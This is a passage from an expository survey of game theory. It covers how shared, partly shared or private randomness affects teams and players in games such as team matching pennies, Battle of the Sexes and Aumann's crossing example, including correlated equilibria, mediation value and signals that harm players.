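Basilico and colleagues estimated the price of uncorrelation, the ratio of what a team earns by coordinating to what it earns by randomising independently, in games with random payoffs between 0 and 1. They generated 100 games of each size and found average ratios close to 1, even with five players. In three-player games, the average settled at about 1.15 as the number of options grew. Teams in these games rarely depend on a few exact matches, and because most combinations earn something, the ratio understates what teams lose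 by not coordinating. Results were similar in most of the specific types of game the researchers tried, except a model of competition between firms, where correlation seemed to matter more as the number of options grew.

### Teams that evade interceptors

The loss from randomising independently grows exponentially with team size only if one teammate who acts differently from the rest can ruin the result for everybody. *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games* (Orzech and Rinard, 2023) studies a game in which acting differently only adds to the team's cost. A team of agents crosses a road network while interceptors choose road segments and raise the cost of using them. In one version, each segment used counts once towards the team's cost, however many agents use it. The agents therefore reduce their cost by travelling together, but they also have to choose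 routes the interceptors can't predict.

Suppose m separate routes, each a single segment, lead to the destination. A segment costs 1, and one interceptor adds α to the cost of one segment. Agents with a secret shared source all take the same random route, at an expected cost of 1 + α/m. Now let k agents choose among the routes independently, with equal probabilities. They leave any given route unused with probability (1 − 1/m)^k, so on average they use

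m(1 − (1 − 1/m)^k)

routes, and their expected cost is higher by the same factor. With ten routes and five agents the factor is about 4.1, whereas the general bound would allow 10,000. Spreading out like this makes sense only if interception is expensive. With ten routes, five agents and α below about 5.2, it is cheaper for them all to take one agreed route and accept that the interceptor will be there.

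On any network, the cost ratio is at most k, the number of agents. This is because each agent could independently draw a route from the distribution that the correlated plan uses for the whole team. The agents would then use at most k times as many segments as one agent would, and be at most k times as likely to meet each interceptor. Orzech and Rinard show that the ratio is also at most the smallest number of segments whose removal would cut off the destination. If the team cares about the time its slowest agent takes, the same bounds hold up to a small factor when α is large.

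### When only some teammates share a source

Many teams have random sources that some members share and others cannot see. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies such teams. Its main example is team matching pennies with three teammates, Ada, Bertrand and Claude. They guarantee 1/8 with private coins and 1/2 with one coin that all three can see. If Ada and Bertrand share a coin and Claude tosses a private one, they guarantee 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

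Now suppose each pair shares a random source, but no source reaches all three teammates. The sources produce independent random numbers x, y and z between 0 and 1. Ada sees x and y, Bertrand sees y and z, and Claude sees z and x. They can still guarantee 1/4 if one pair uses its shared source and the third teammate randomises separately. It isn't obvious that using the other two sources can raise this guarantee.

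One natural rule is to choose heads if the two numbers you see add up to at most 1, and tails otherwise. It guarantees 1/4, not the 1/6 that Brice and colleagues give. Their figure is the probability that x + y + z is at most 1, but all three players choose heads whenever no two of the numbers add up to more than 1. This condition holds whenever all three numbers are at most 1/2, which has probability 1/8. It also holds with probability 1/24 for each number that could be the only one above 1/2, which adds another 1/8. By symmetry, all three players choose tails with probability 1/4 as well, so the rule guarantees only as much as the simpler plan.

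A threshold rule does better. Each teammate chooses heads if both numbers they see are above some threshold a, and tails otherwise. All three choose heads if all three numbers are above a, which has probability (1 − a)³. If only one number is at or below a, the teammate who cannot see it chooses heads while the others choose tails. All three therefore choose tails exactly when at least two numbers are at or below a, which has probability

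3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³.

Raising a makes "all tails" more likely and "all heads" less likely. The opponent will choose the side on which the team matches less often, so the best threshold makes the two probabilities equal:

(1 − a)³ = 3a² − 2a³.

Expanding the left-hand side gives 1 − 3a + 3a² − a³. After the 3a² terms cancel, the condition becomes

a³ − 3a + 1 = 0.

The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.3473, and the team's guarantee is (1 − 0.3473)³, or about 0.278.

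With a threshold of 1/2, the teammates would match 5/8 of the time instead of about 5/9, but they would all choose heads with probability only 1/8, and the opponent would choose heads. Swapping heads and tails in half of the games would raise the guarantee to 5/16, or about 0.31. But to swap together, they would need a random source that all three could see, which would let them guarantee 1/2 anyway.

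Brice and colleagues prove that no rule guarantees more than the best threshold rule. Under any given rule, each value of x gives some probability of "all heads" and some probability of "all tails", and the rule's overall result is the average of these pairs. A suitable mixture of two values of x does at least as well on both probabilities, so the team can replace the continuous source with a biased coin. The same holds for y and z. Each teammate then has four possible observations and 16 possible rules, which leaves 16³ = 4,096 combinations of rules and three biases to choose. A computer solver confirmed that the best of these guarantees about 0.278.

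Larger teams do not seem to benefit from using all their sources at once.

| Teammates | Private sources | One source for each pair | One source for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **3** | 1/8 | 0.278 | 1/2 |
| **4** | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| **5** | 1/32 | 0.139 | 1/2 |

Four teammates do best by splitting into two pairs. Each pair follows its own shared coin, and the team ignores the other four sources. Five teammates do best as a pair and a trio, with the trio using the threshold rule. Brice and colleagues conjecture that this pattern holds for every team size, and have verified it for up to seven teammates.

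### Keeping the signal secret

A random source that the opponent can see does not help the team. The opponent can respond separately to each value of the source, so the team's guarantee is an average of what it can guarantee after each value. By the averaging argument, the team does at least as well by always playing as if the best value had come up. In team matching pennies, teammates who both follow a coin that the opponent can see earn 0. They do better to ignore it and toss private coins, which earns them 1/4.

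Teammates can randomise together before play, so they don't need a signal during it. Farina describes a team that meets in secret beforehand, writes several joint plans, puts each in an envelope and draws one at random. For a single round, an agreement that both will choose heads is therefore as good as a shared coin if the teammates settled on it by a secret coin toss. The agreement fails if they reuse it and the opponent can observe earlier rounds. Farina adds that teammates who cannot meet just before play could use a common clock to select an envelope. An opponent may be able to read the same clock, so the rule linking times to envelopes must stay secret.

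A team's randomness can also be only partly secret. In *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, Valizadeh and Gohari (2017) study a repeated game in which a player, or a team acting as one, has a single source of randomness and the opponent sees a signal related to it. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain result. The highest payoff the team can secure in the long run depends only on how much entropy the source has left after the opponent sees the signal. Telling the team what the opponent saw would not raise this payoff.

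For example, suppose the teammates in team matching pennies see a new fair coin toss before each round, and the opponent sees each toss correctly 89% of the time. About half a bit per toss remains hidden from the opponent. If the teammates follow each toss, the opponent chooses the opposite of what they saw and the team earns only 0.11 on average. The team can do better by combining many past tosses into fewer, more secret bits. The opponent could correctly guess whether ten tosses included an odd number of heads only about 54% of the time. More efficient methods extract nearly one secret bit for every two tosses. By using these bits in almost half of the rounds, the team can average about 1/2 in those rounds and almost 1/4 overall, even if it earns nothing in the others. If the teammates can also toss private coins in the remaining rounds, they average nearly 3/8.

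Teammates can even turn private randomness into shared randomness. In Gossner and Tomala's model, teammates see each other's past choices exactly, while the opponent sees them only through noise. If the teammates randomise privately, the opponent knows the record of their past choices only in part, so they can extract secret bits from it to coordinate later choices. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the teammates also see what the opponent observes, but Valizadeh and Gohari prove that the team can secure the same payoff without that assumption.

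### How much teammates have to communicate

A team without a shared source of randomness can also coordinate over a private channel. In team matching pennies, teammate 1 could toss a coin before each round and send teammate 2 the result, which takes one bit. Cuff (2008), in *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables*, asks how few bits per round a two-person team needs to reach a given average payoff in a repeated game.

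How much teammates must communicate to reach a target payoff depends on what the information theorist Aaron Wyner called common information. This is roughly the number of shared random bits per round that two separate people need to produce a given pattern of joint choices, if each can also randomise privately. It is zero for independent choices and one bit for two people who always match on a fair coin toss. Cuff proves that the required communication rate is the lowest average common information among all the combinations of plans that reach the target payoff. For example, if the teammates send one bit every second round and toss private coins in the other rounds, they earn an average of (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8 using half a bit per round.

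Teammates may have to send more bits than the information one choice gives about the other. Suppose teammate 2 should copy teammate 1's fair coin toss a quarter of the time and otherwise choose "pass". Knowing one choice then gives only 0.25 bits of information about the other, but without a shared source of randomness, teammate 1 has to send about 0.81 bits per round. If they share enough random bits, sending 0.25 is sufficient, even though the shared bits are unrelated to the coin toss. Shared randomness can therefore reduce the communication a team needs, and can replace it altogether when the team only needs to match.

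### Trying again

Repeated attempts can make up for the lack of a shared source of randomness, though the team may have to wait much longer to succeed. In *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe two robots trying to get one of them through a guarded door. In each round, each robot either crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If one robot crosses while the guard scans the other, the team succeeds. If the guard scans the robot that crosses, the team can try again. If both robots cross, they jam in the door and break, and the team fails for good.

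A fixed plan in which robot 1 always crosses never succeeds, because the guard always scans robot 1. If a secret shared coin picks which robot crosses, the team succeeds with probability 1/2 in each round and never breaks a robot. It is therefore certain to succeed eventually and needs two rounds on average.

Robots with private sources can instead each cross with a small probability ε. Whichever robot the guard scans, a round brings success with probability ε(1 − ε) and permanent failure with probability ε². Otherwise, nothing changes. The team's eventual probability of success is therefore

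ε(1 − ε)/(ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

The robots can make the chance of failure as small as they like, but not zero. Each round decides the outcome with probability ε, so a 99% chance of success takes 100 rounds on average. In team matching pennies, by contrast, making the probabilities smaller doesn't help, because the team has only one attempt and earns nothing by waiting.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

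Correlated plans are often both better and easier to compute than independent ones. In a one-round game, the team's expected payoff against each opponent choice is linear in the probabilities of the team's joint choices. Finding the best correlated plan is therefore a linear program, solvable in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. That table grows exponentially with the number of teammates, so the computation is still difficult for large teams.

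Finding the best independent strategies means maximising products of probabilities, and a team can reach a point where no small change helps even though a much better plan exists. The problem is FNP-hard, so no polynomial-time method solves it unless P = NP. The solution can also involve irrational numbers, such as the 2 − √2 above, even when all the payoffs are whole numbers.

One practical method optimises one teammate's strategy at a time while holding the others fixed. Basilico and colleagues found that it came close to the best known solutions in random games when they ran it from many starting points. But if it starts with both teammates always choosing tails in team matching pennies, it stays there and guarantees the team 0, because neither teammate can improve the result alone. A general-purpose optimiser gave better solutions but ran out of memory on the largest games. In three-player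 games, it usually found the exact optimum when each player had up to 15 options.

The comparison changes when a game has several moves and the players gain information during play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) compares teams that can communicate throughout the game, teams that can only coordinate on a randomly drawn plan beforehand, and teams that can do neither.

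| What the teammates can do | One-round game | Game with several moves |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomise independently** | FNP-hard | FNP-hard |
| **Draw a secret joint plan before play** | Polynomial time | FNP-hard |
| **Also communicate privately during play** | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Private communication makes the problem easier because the team can then act as a single player who knows everything its members know. As in the lamp game, it can also earn the team more than any shared coin flip. In one of Celli and Gatti's examples, one teammate sees the opponent's move. The team earns 1 if that teammate can tell the others, but only 1/m if they have to rely on a joint plan drawn at random beforehand, where m is the number of options.

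Partly shared sources of randomness make the problem harder still. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini show that deciding whether such a team can guarantee a given payoff is NEXP-hard when the game is described compactly, so no polynomial-time method exists even if P = NP. The problem is hard because the number of different observations a teammate may have to respond to grows exponentially with the number of sources they can see.

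## Signals that players with partly different interests will follow

Teammates have no reason to depart from a plan that is best for the team. When interests partly differ, a player may gain by departing from the signalled plan, so a signal is useful only if each player wants to follow it.

### Battle of the Sexes

Two players each choose X or Y. Both want to match, but player 1 prefers to match on X and player 2 prefers to match on Y. Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016), in *Coordination via correlation*, use these payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell:

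| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses X** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Y** | 0, 0 | 3, 9 |

Both X and both Y are Nash equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite with probability 3/4. Player 1 earns an average of 1/4 × 9 = 9/4 from X and 3/4 × 3 = 9/4 from Y, and the same holds for player 2 with X and Y swapped. They fail to match 5/8 of the time, usually because both choose their own favourite. Either player could guarantee an average of 9/4 against any opponent by choosing their favourite with probability 1/4, so in the mixed equilibrium neither gains from having a partner who also wants to match.

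Suppose both players watch a fair coin and choose X on heads and Y on tails. Each earns 9 half the time and 3 the other half, for an average of 6. On heads, player 2 would prefer that both chose Y, but would earn nothing instead of 3 by switching alone. Player 1 is in the same position on tails, so neither has a reason to ignore the coin.

As the averaging argument implies, a fixed agreement on X earns the same total as the coin, 12. But it gives player 2 only 3, and there is no reason in the game for player 2, rather than player 1, to accept the smaller share. The coin makes the split fair, since each player expects 6 before the toss. Players who meet repeatedly could instead take turns getting the larger share, which also averages 6 each.

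### Correlated equilibrium

Players will not obey every signal that would benefit them on average. Aumann describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players earn 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 6 and the other player 0. If they used a coin toss to assign one player to defect and the other to cooperate, each would earn 3 on average. But the player assigned to cooperate would earn 0 by obeying and 1 by defecting.

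To state the condition for obedience, suppose a mediator draws a pair of choices (a, b) with probability P(a, b), and privately recommends a to player 1 and b to player 2. Let u(a, b) be player 1's payoff. The plan is a correlated equilibrium if, for every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

Σ_b P(a, b) [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

and the same condition holds for player 2. The sum runs over everything player 2 might do. On hearing a, player 1 can work out how likely each b is by dividing P(a, b) by the total probability of hearing a. The average gain from choosing a instead of a′ is therefore the sum above divided by that total, and the division does not affect its sign.

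In Battle of the Sexes, the condition becomes four inequalities:

- Player 1 obeys X if 3P(X, X) ≥ P(X, Y).
- Player 1 obeys Y if P(Y, Y) ≥ 3P(Y, X).
- Player 2 obeys X if P(X, X) ≥ 3P(Y, X).
- Player 2 obeys Y if 3P(Y, Y) ≥ P(X, Y).

The public coin satisfies all four conditions because it never produces a mismatch. The mixed equilibrium gives the pairs XX, XY, YX and YY probabilities of 3/16, 9/16, 1/16 and 3/16, so all four conditions hold as equalities.

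Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which each player's recommendation carries no information about the others. Any average of Nash equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, because averaging plans that satisfy the inequalities gives a plan that satisfies them too. For example, the public coin is an even mixture of "both X" and "both Y".

A correlated equilibrium does not require an actual mediator, because whatever the players happen to know can serve as their signals. Aumann proved that players' choices form a correlated equilibrium whenever each player chooses what is best given their own information and all players started with the same beliefs. The second assumption is strong, because it means that two people can assign different probabilities to an event only if they have learned different things.

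### Why private recommendations are enough

A mediator who only recommends actions can support every pattern of play that other signals can, whether those signals are symbols on a screen, the weather or a private tip. Suppose each player has a rule for acting on the signals. A mediator could collect the signals, apply each player's rule and tell that player only the resulting action. A player who chose A after several different signals did so because A was best after each of them, so A is still best when the player knows only that one of those signals came up.

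This argument applies the economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle. Forges and Ray note that the mediator may not reproduce the players' beliefs at the moment of choice, even though their choices follow the same probabilities. The principle also assumes that the players already read the original signals in the same way. A recommendation such as "choose X" needs little interpretation, but players who see the symbol "@" first have to settle what it means.

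Because a signal need only recommend an option to each player, finding the best signal is a linear program. The unknowns are the probabilities P(a, b), and both the obedience conditions and the total expected payoff are linear in them. With n players and m options each, there are m^n probabilities and n × m(m − 1) obedience conditions. Finding the best Nash equilibrium is harder because P must also be a product of the players' separate probabilities, which is not a linear condition.

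### Aumann's example

Players who follow a public coin can only select among Nash equilibria. Aumann showed in 1974 that private signals can do better. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) uses a version of his example that can be pictured as two drivers reaching a crossing together, each of whom can insist on going first or yield.

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 insists |
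|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

In the pure equilibria, one driver insists and the other yields, for a total of 6. In a mixed equilibrium, each driver tosses a fair coin to decide. On average, insisting then earns 5/2 and yielding earns (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2, for a total of 5. Both drivers yielding gives the highest total in the table, 8, but each would then prefer to insist.

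Suppose a mediator picks one of the three combinations other than "both insist", each with equal probability, and tells each driver only their own part. Each driver earns (5 + 4 + 1)/3 = 10/3 on average.

| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Private coins** | 5/2 | 5/2 | 5 |
| **Player 1 always insists, player 2 yields** | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| **Public coin decides who insists** | 3 | 3 | 6 |
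| **Private recommendations** | 10/3 | 10/3 | 20/3 |

A driver who hears "insist" knows that the other has heard "yield", since the mediator never tells both to insist. Obeying earns 5, while yielding would earn 4. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying earns an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2, and insisting would earn (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2, so the driver gains nothing by disobeying. The game is symmetric, so these two checks cover both drivers.

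The plan would fail if the mediator announced both recommendations. When both were "yield", each driver would know that the other was about to yield, and would insist to earn 5 instead of 4. If both insisted, they would earn nothing. Players who have seen exactly the same signal will follow it only if it recommends a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so no public signal can raise the average total above 6. Private recommendations can add the extra 2/3 only because a driver who hears "yield" fears that the other may be about to insist. Extra information never lowers what a team with common payoffs can achieve, because its members can agree to ignore it, but these drivers cannot be relied on to ignore what they have learned.

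No other self-enforcing signal earns a higher total. Let x be the probability that both yield, y the probability that only player 1 insists, and z the probability that only player 2 does. Player 1 obeys "yield" only if x is at most z, since insisting gains 1 when the other yields and loses 1 when the other insists. Likewise, player 2 obeys only if x is at most y. Since x is no larger than y or z, and the three add up to at most 1, x is at most 1/3. The total is 8x + 6(y + z), which equals 6(x + y + z) + 2x, so it is at most 6 + 2/3.

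Under the best plan, a driver told to yield earns the same on average by yielding or insisting, so it may seem that the driver can't be relied on to obey. A small change to the plan gives the driver a reason to obey. If both yield with probability 0.30 instead of 1/3, and each of the two combinations in which only one yields has probability 0.35, a driver told to yield earns about 2.38 by obeying and 2.31 by insisting. The drivers' combined average payoff falls only from 6.67 to 6.60.

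Aumann's device with three equally likely outcomes produces the same plan without a mediator, if player 1 insists when the first outcome comes up and player 2 insists when the third does.

### How much a signal can add

Ashlagi and colleagues measure the benefit of signals with the mediation value, which is the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium divided by the highest total in a Nash equilibrium. They consider only games without negative payoffs. In Aumann's example the mediation value is (20/3)/6 = 10/9.

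For games with two players and two options each, they prove that the mediation value can get arbitrarily close to 4/3 but cannot exceed it. Replacing the 5s in Aumann's example with a larger number k, and the 4s with k − 1, brings the value closer to this limit as k grows. The drivers still obey the same recommendations, which now earn a total of 4k/3, while the best Nash equilibrium earns k + 1. With k = 100, the totals are about 133 and 101. As k grows, the total from "both yield" approaches twice that of either pure equilibrium, but the mediator can still recommend it only a third of the time.

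The limit disappears if one of the two players has a third option. Ashlagi and colleagues construct a family of such games in which one combination of choices is worth far more than the rest, but independent play rarely reaches it. In one instance that combination is worth about 2,500, and the mixed equilibrium reaches it about four times in a million. A self-enforcing signal can send the players there one time in a hundred, because its other recommendations make disobeying risky. Players who follow the signal earn a total of about 29, compared with 4 in the best Nash equilibrium, and across the family this ratio has no upper bound.

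Adding a third player has the same effect. In the next game, player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses S or T. The cells give the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| | Player 1 chooses A | Player 1 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Players 2 and 3 choose L and S** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Players 2 and 3 choose R and S** | 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| **Players 2 and 3 choose L and T** | 4, 4, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
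| **Players 2 and 3 choose R and T** | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 3, 0 |

The players earn nothing in any Nash equilibrium of this game. The three players cannot all randomise in equilibrium, because player 2 would then be indifferent between L and R only if player 1 chose A with probability 3/7, while player 3 would be indifferent between S and T only if that probability were 1/2. Ashlagi and colleagues rule out the other cases one by one, leaving only equilibria in which player 2 chooses L and player 3 chooses S.

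A signal can fix this by linking the choices of players 2 and 3. A fair coin, which player 1 cannot see, determines whether they are told to play R and S or L and T. A separate fair coin determines whether player 1 is told to play A or B. Player 1 then earns 3 on average from either option. When player 2 is told to play L, obeying earns 2 on average and disobeying earns 3/2. In every other case, players 2 and 3 earn the same whether they obey or not. The total payoff averages (2 + 2 + 8 + 5)/4 = 17/4, compared with 0 in every Nash equilibrium, so the mediation value is infinite.

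The ratio is infinite partly because its denominator is zero. If every payoff were 1 higher, the same signal would earn 7.25 and every Nash equilibrium would earn 3, a ratio of only about 2.4.

The mediation value can have a lower limit in games with more structure. In the congestion games that Ashlagi and colleagues study, each player picks a facility and earns an amount that depends on how many others pick it. If crowding never raises anyone's payoff, the mediation value is 1 with two players but unbounded with three players and two facilities. If payoffs fall linearly with the number of players at a facility, it is at most about 1.62 for any number of players sharing two facilities.

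### Why the measure is always 1 for a team

In a common-payoff game, the combination of choices with the highest payoff is a Nash equilibrium, and players cannot earn more than that by following a signal. The mediation value is therefore 1 for every such game with a positive maximum payoff, including the matching game, where players earn twice as much with a shared coin as with two private coins.

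Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. The mediation value compares the best signal with the best equilibrium, so it assumes that players without a signal have found the best equilibrium. Ashlagi and colleagues call the choice of baseline "a matter of taste" and mention the worst equilibrium as an alternative. With the worst equilibrium as baseline, the ratio is 2 in the matching game and 2/(2/3) = 3 in Hi-Lo.

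The right baseline depends on what the players can do without the signal. If they can talk beforehand, the fair comparison is with the best equilibrium, and a team gains nothing from a shared coin flip. For strangers who play once, that baseline assumes an agreement they never made. The price of uncorrelation also compares the best result with a signal to the best result without one, but it can exceed 1 because an opponent punishes a team that settles on one combination of actions.

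Battle of the Sexes also has a mediation value of 1, because the players earn a total of 12 whether they follow the coin or play either pure equilibrium. The measure uses only the total payoff, so it doesn't capture the fairness that would make the players want the coin.

Ashlagi and colleagues also measure how much is lost because a mediator cannot enforce its recommendations. They divide the highest total payoff in the matrix by the highest total payoff in a correlated equilibrium. This ratio is 8/(20/3) = 6/5 in Aumann's example and 1 in every common-payoff game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players defect whatever the mediator recommends, it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the payoffs.

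### Equilibria with three or more randomising players

Players at a mixed equilibrium may want to know whether a signal could improve on it, regardless of what they would earn at the game's best equilibrium. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) gives a general answer that depends only on how many players randomise.

Linear inequalities define the correlated equilibria of a game, so the equilibria form a solid with flat faces. A linear program over this solid always has an optimal solution at a corner. A plan that is not at a corner is an average of two other correlated equilibria. Unless a planner values those two equally, one is better than the plan and the other is worse.

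If n players have two options each, there are 2n obedience conditions, and a corner can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations. When all n players randomise independently, all 2^n combinations can occur. With three players, that is 8 combinations, but a corner allows at most 7, so an equilibrium in which all three randomise independently cannot be at a corner.

Rudov and colleagues extend this to players with different numbers of options. They consider regular equilibria, roughly those that shift only slightly when the payoffs change slightly. A regular equilibrium is at a corner exactly when at most two players randomise. They also prove that, in almost all games, the players could sustain a higher total payoff than they get in an equilibrium where three or more of them randomise. They may achieve this by using a signal or by moving to a Nash equilibrium with less randomising.

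When only two players randomise, their number does not determine whether the mixed equilibrium is the best plan. In Aumann's example, it is at a corner, and it is the best plan for making both drivers insist or both yield as often as possible, but not for maximising their total payoff.

### Games in which signals add nothing

In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, no self-enforcing signal changes the average payoffs. By the minimax theorem, there is a number v such that player 1 can guarantee winning at least v on average and player 2 can guarantee losing at most v on average. Either player can ignore a signal and use the strategy that gives this guarantee. If both prefer to obey the signal, player 1 must be winning at least v and player 2 losing at most v, so player 1 wins exactly v from player 2 on average.

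This proof applies only to two-player games. Team matching pennies has three players, and a secret coin helps the two teammates because they would otherwise randomise separately against their opponent.

Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, identify the full class of two-player games, wider than games of pure conflict, in which signals cannot improve on any Nash equilibrium where both players use all their options.

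Signals can also be useless when interests largely agree. Some games have a potential, a single function that changes by as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their choice. In a common-payoff game, the payoff itself is a potential. Neyman proved in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997) that if choices lie on a continuous scale and the potential is smooth and concave (roughly, it has no separate peaks with a valley between them), every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of pure combinations that maximise the potential.

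For example, suppose the players in the matching game have sliders instead of buttons. Each player sets a slider between 0 and 1, and both earn 1 minus the square of the distance between their settings. Each player's best setting is the average setting they expect from the other. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 should therefore choose 1/2, instead of tossing a coin between 0 and 1. The only correlated equilibria are those in which the players always match and earn 1. Two players tossing coins can be in equilibrium with buttons because buttons offer no halfway choice.

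If the potential is strictly concave and the range of choices includes its endpoints, the game has only one correlated equilibrium, which is also its only Nash equilibrium. One standard case is a Cournot oligopoly, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Forges and Ray recount a 1996 proof by Liu that a signal cannot change the outcome if the price falls linearly with output and each firm's cost per unit is constant.

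### Committing before the signal arrives

Some signals that players would disobey after hearing their recommendations become usable if the players commit beforehand. Forges and Ray illustrate this with a game due to Moulin and Vial:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Centre** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. Player 1 always earns more from Top than from Bottom, and player 2 always earns more from Left than from Middle. Once Bottom is ruled out, player 2 also earns more from Left than from Right, and player 1's best response to Left is Top. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore Top and Left, where each player earns 3.

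Suppose a device picks one of the three cells on the diagonal from Top-Left to Bottom-Right, each with probability 1/3. Each player would earn (3 + 7 + 2)/3 = 4 on average, but player 1 would not always follow the device's recommendations. If it recommends "Bottom" to player 1, it must have recommended "Right" to player 2, so player 1 can earn 4 from Top instead of 2 from Bottom.

The plan works if each player must decide before the draw whether to let the device choose for them. If player 1 opts out while player 2 stays in, player 2 is equally likely to play each column. Player 1 then earns (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3 from Top, the same from Centre and 1 from Bottom. All are below 4, so player 1 prefers to commit, and a similar calculation holds for player 2.

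A plan to which every player would commit in this way is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In the earlier notation, it requires for every fixed alternative a′ that

Σ_{a, b} P(a, b) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_{a, b} P(a, b) u(a′, b),

with the same condition for player 2. Each player makes one comparison before the draw, and not a separate comparison after each recommendation. Adding up the obedience conditions for all the recommendations gives this inequality, so every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

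Commitment adds nothing when every player has only two options. A player who opts out and always chooses A behaves differently from an obedient player only when the device would have picked B, so opting out is profitable exactly when disobeying an instruction to choose B is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who always defected while the other followed the coin would average (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5, more than the 3 from committing.

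Commitment can help more when players choose amounts on a continuous scale. *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) studies two-player games with quadratic payoffs and a concave potential, where ordinary signals can't improve on the Nash equilibrium. If both players commit to following a signal before they see it, both can still earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, sometimes substantially more, and the best plan needs only two combinations of choices. The examples include two competing firms and two people who contribute to a public good.

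*Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) treats this kind of commitment as delegation to an intermediary, such as a platform or a cartel. An intermediary that can also punish anyone who opts out can sustain more plans, because it only has to give each player as much as that player could guarantee against hostile opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, so such an intermediary could enforce the coin that earns each player 3.

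Coordination that helps the players can hurt others, such as the customers of firms that coordinate their output, and an intermediary may have aims of its own. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg therefore look for games in which even a punishing intermediary can sustain only one outcome. Suppose everyone earns 10 in one combination of choices, and each player can guarantee 10 by playing their part in it. If every other combination has a lower total, any other plan leaves at least one player with less than 10 on average, and that player would refuse to delegate. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that, up to a rescaling of each player's payoffs, these are the only games in which the outcome is unique.

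### Signals that do harm

Players may obey a signal that makes them worse off than they would be without it. In Aumann's crossing example, a badly designed mediator might choose with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one driver insists, including the one in which both insist and earn nothing.

A driver who hears "yield" knows that the other will insist, so obeying earns 1 and disobeying earns 0. A driver who hears "insist" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so obeying earns an average of (5 + 0)/2 = 5/2, and yielding would earn the same, (4 + 1)/2 = 5/2. Neither driver can therefore gain by disobeying alone. But their combined payoff averages only (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4, compared with 5 when they toss private coins, so both would be better off without the mediator.

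Bradonjić, Ercal and colleagues (2014), in *The Price of Mediation*, measure such harm by dividing the lowest total in any correlated equilibrium by the lowest total in any Nash equilibrium. The ratio here is 4/5. They prove that with two players, two options each and no negative payoffs, the ratio is always above 2/3 but can get arbitrarily close to it. To show how close it can get, they use a rescaled form of the version of Aumann's example with k in place of 5, which also shows how much a signal can help.

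| Total payoff | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful recommendations** | 6.7 | 26.7 | 133.3 |
| **Pure equilibrium** | 6 | 21 | 101 |
| **Private coins** | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| **Harmful recommendations** | 4 | 14 | 67.3 |

When each player has three options, the harm has no such limit. Bradonjić and colleagues construct a family of games with a single Nash equilibrium and a signal that almost never leads players to it. In one instance, players earn a total of 1,010 at the Nash equilibrium but average about 19 when they obey the signal. Each recommendation is a best response to what the others are likely to be told, so no player can restore the better outcome alone.

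Even a well-meaning mediator can cause this kind of loss. Bradonjić and colleagues point out that finding the best recommendations can require a lot of information and computing time, so designers often settle for rules of thumb. The players' willingness to follow such a rule doesn't prove that the rule is good.

In the matching game, Hi-Lo and Battle of the Sexes, however, no self-enforcing signal can do worse than the mixed equilibrium. A player can always ignore the signal and take whatever they can guarantee alone, so a signal they are willing to follow must give them at least that much. The guaranteed amounts in these games are 1/2, 2/3 and 9/4, the same as players earn in the mixed equilibria. If the players in the matching game read the same coin in opposite ways, they earn 0, but either of them would gain by ignoring it. In Aumann's example, a driver can guarantee only 1, by always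 yielding, while each driver earns 5/2 with private coins. A signal that both drivers are willing to follow could therefore give them less than private coins would.

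## Whether people follow shared signals in experiments

A player has reason to obey a self-enforcing signal only if they expect the others to obey it too. In laboratory experiments, people follow some of these signals almost every time and mostly ignore others. Even when most people follow a signal, their earnings can stay nearly the same.

### A public signal in Battle of the Sexes

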